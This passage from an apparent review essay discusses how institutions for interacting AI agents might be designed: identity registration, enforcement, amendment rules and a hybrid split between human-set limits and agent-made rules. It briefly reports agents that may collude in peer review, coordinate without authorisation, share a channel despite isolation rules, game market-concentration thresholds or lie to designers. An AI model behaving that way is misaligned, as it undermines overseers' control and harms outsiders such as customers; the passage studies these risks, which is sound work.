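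| Learning and adaptation | Rules have unintended effects | Researchers compare groups of agents under different rules |

Törnberg has built five of these principles into MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that he runs, but he reports no results from it. He expects the principles to conflict. Credits for reviewing may produce careless reviews or groups of agents that approve one another's work. Promoting editors for good performance may concentrate power among those already established. Transparency may help agents coordinate in ways nobody has authorised.

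He therefore proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents do the same tasks under different rules. Researchers could then isolate the effect of a single rule, which is hard to do in human societies. Such experiments could show whether agents stay within the goals people set, but Törnberg points out that they could not show whether those goals are legitimate.

### Identity and shared judgments

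An institution can sanction an agent only if it can identify the agent and whoever is responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity was a human invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE to tax and conscript people, and Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts. Today, a firm has to register before it can sue or be sued.

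The simplest equivalent would be to require every agent to have a registered human owner, but this may not be enough. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and owners increasingly give agents instructions so general that they cannot predict what the agents will do. Governments might also license agents for fields such as finance or law, or confine them to approved platforms that can monitor them.

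Designers must also decide how long records should last. A permanent blacklist could exclude an agent for a single accidental breach, and long records can steer all the business to a few established agents. Erasing old records helps newcomers but also cheats. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 result by Pei that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among those with a medium lifespan.

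Copying agents also raises the question of who owes what. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated 16 agents and 16 exact copies planning routes for customers under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier. Under the second, the original owner licensed the copy's skill and received the payment. Under the third, the original and its copy shared a single duty to the customer. All 64 tasks went identically under each set of rules, but different parties owned the copies, owed the work or received the payment. Since every task succeeded, the simulation can't show which rules work best, but it does show that the technology doesn't settle these questions, so whoever writes the rules has to decide them.

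In earlier work from 2012, Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast described how a community's ordinary members can enforce rules without a police force if a shared institution decides what conduct is punishable. No member has to punish alone, because each can expect the others to act on the same ruling. To win this support, the institution's rulings need to be clear, stable, general and impartial.

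In the server example, the three firms might agree that urgent jobs can jump the queue but disagree about which jobs are urgent. If the designer published a ruling, the other two firms' agents would know whether to punish the agent that jumped by refusing to swap with it. Such rulings could also solve the problem in the gossip experiment, where a signal of 0 or 1 was of little use until the agents shared a convention about its meaning.

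### What designers don't know

Hayek objected that planners lack the knowledge individuals have of their own circumstances. The Cournot experiment was unusually easy in this respect because its designers knew the demand for both products and every firm's costs. A regulator in a real market may not know whether a firm specialises because of lower costs or a tacit understanding with its rival.

Designers can ask agents for what they know, but the agents may have reasons to lie. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about bargaining between two parties who each have private information. They proved that, in general, no set of rules can ensure at the same time that every worthwhile deal happens, that nobody expects to lose by taking part, and that no outside money is needed.

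Take the large job that helps firm A but slows firm B's work. Suppose A's benefit and B's loss could each be anything from 0 to 8 points, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows only its own figure. Under the best possible rules without a subsidy, the job runs only when the benefit exceeds the loss by at least 2 points. This achieves 84% of the gains that full information would allow.

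The theorem limits agents that bargain by themselves as much as it limits designers. An outsider could, however, make up the remaining 16% with a subsidy. Ghoroghi concludes that designers should decide openly which of the three aims to relax and by how much.

The knowledge objection is strongest against detailed rules, such as a rota that an operator writes without knowing which jobs are urgent. It is weaker against limits that protect outsiders, because the agents may know their own jobs best but have no particular knowledge of the harm they do to others, and little reason to find out.

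### Captured enforcers and rules on paper

An enforcer with the power to help outsiders can also use it to favour someone. A platform that sets the rules for a market may run its own agents there, and could set thresholds that its rivals cross more often. Harsher sanctions make favouritism worse because they make larger bribes worthwhile. A firm facing a fine of 1,800 would gain by paying an enforcer anything less than that to overlook the offence, whereas a firm facing a fine of 630 would gain only if the bribe were below 630.

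The governance graph offers some protection. The Oracle and Controller follow fixed rules, so no agent can bribe or persuade them, and anyone can compare the log with the published manifest. But these safeguards only ensure that the software applies the rules as written. Whoever writes the manifest can still choose thresholds that favour one firm. Ghoroghi has the same worry about the simulation that checks commands in a building. The simulation can be inaccurate, so someone has to audit it, publish how large its errors may be and compensate people when it wrongly blocks a command.

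Agents' behaviour can also differ from the formal rules. In the July incident, the rules required agents to be isolated, but in practice they shared a channel. The written ban in the Cournot market changed the prompts but had little effect on the market. Törnberg connects this gap to a long-standing finding in the sociology of organisations that formal structures can become detached from everyday work.

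Enforcement narrows this gap but can create another, because agents may satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. In the Cournot market, a firm could show recovery once the HHI fell to 0.65, a level at which it could still have 77% of a product's sales. The average HHI under sanctions works out to about 0.63, just under the limit. Agents may have aimed for the threshold, but the runs varied too much for an average to establish this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds, and recommend testing the rules for loopholes and revising them.

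### Designed rules can lock in too

A designer can replace a bad rule without waiting for 75 of 100 agents to switch together, which is an advantage over the emergent lock-ins described earlier. But this helps only if the person with the authority to change the rule wants to change it. A rule may benefit its author, or the author may no longer be paying attention.

Some designs deliberately make rules hard to change. In Ghoroghi's proposal, higher rules govern how agents and people change ordinary ones, and amending a higher rule takes a more demanding procedure. Suppose ten firms vote independently on amendments. A useful change that each firm supports with a probability of 80% passes 97% of the time if six votes are enough, but only 11% of the time if all ten must agree. A harmful change that each supports with a probability of 30% passes 5% of the time with six votes and almost never if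 all ten must agree. A higher threshold therefore protects good rules but also makes bad ones harder to replace. Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of amending each rule as a design choice, but has no general answer for how difficult it should be.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that people should build institutions for agents on the open internet now, before social patterns become hard to change. Ruan takes a checklist of 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons and applies it to OpenClaw, a system whose users run agents independently and connect them through shared registries and a social network called Moltbook. At most 19% of the functions had any institution to perform them, and Ruan found no coordination between the institutions that existed.

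That score shows that agents lack many institutions that Parsons thought human societies need, but it does not show that agents need them too. Ruan calls the checklist a specification for designers, not a prediction, and accepts that deceptive agents would try to get around the institutions. Designers who move early also have to write rules when they know least about how the agents behave. If the rules are hard to amend, early mistakes may last as long as any bad convention.

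### Limits from people, rules from agents

Many of these problems come from asking designers to do too much or too little. In a hybrid system, people could decide who the agents are, what they must not do to others and the punishments for serious breaches, and leave the remaining rules to the agents.

| | People fix | Agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every agent has a registered owner | Whom to trade slots with |
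| Rules | No agreements on prices, no harm to other services | The rota, swaps and priorities |
| Enforcement | A shared log, deposits and suspension for breaking a limit | Milder sanctions, such as refusing a swap |
| Revision | A demanding procedure for changing the limits | A simple majority for changing the rota |

This division uses the agents' knowledge of their own jobs and protects outsiders whether or not they can retaliate. It also entrenches few rules, so a mistake in the rota is easy to correct.

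The boundary between the two columns is harder to enforce than it looks in the table. Agents could use the same procedure to agree on a rota for whose job runs first, which is harmless, or a rota for which firm serves which customer, which is market division. The people who set the limits also have to know whom the agents might harm, and may overlook those with no way to complain. Allowing outsiders to bring a case against a registered owner would help, because the designers wouldn't have to foresee every harm.

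Experiments have tested only parts of this arrangement. In the studies of contracts and the simulated fishery, agents made rules that software enforced, but they could not harm anyone outside the group. The Cournot experiment included customers as outsiders, but its firms wrote no rules. None of these studies let agents write their own rules within limits that protect outsiders, although Törnberg's proposed experiments could be extended to do so.

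Supporters of emergent order accept part of the case for limiting it. Hayek thought some rules need an organisation to enforce them. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, concede that AI can strengthen "perverse" emergent orders, such as conspiracy networks and electoral manipulation. They still prefer voluntary standards and private governance, supported by a federal structure, so that developers can keep experimenting. Their paper is about generative AI in general, not dealings among agents.

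Supporters of design also concede a good deal. Törnberg accepts that institutions also emerge through interaction and that principles taken from human societies may fail among agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and the entry of new competitors. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should bear the risk of acting on so little evidence. Agents and their owners may lose useful arrangements nobody had thought of if people set limits too early, but if people wait for harm, the losses fall first on outsiders, who never agreed to take part.
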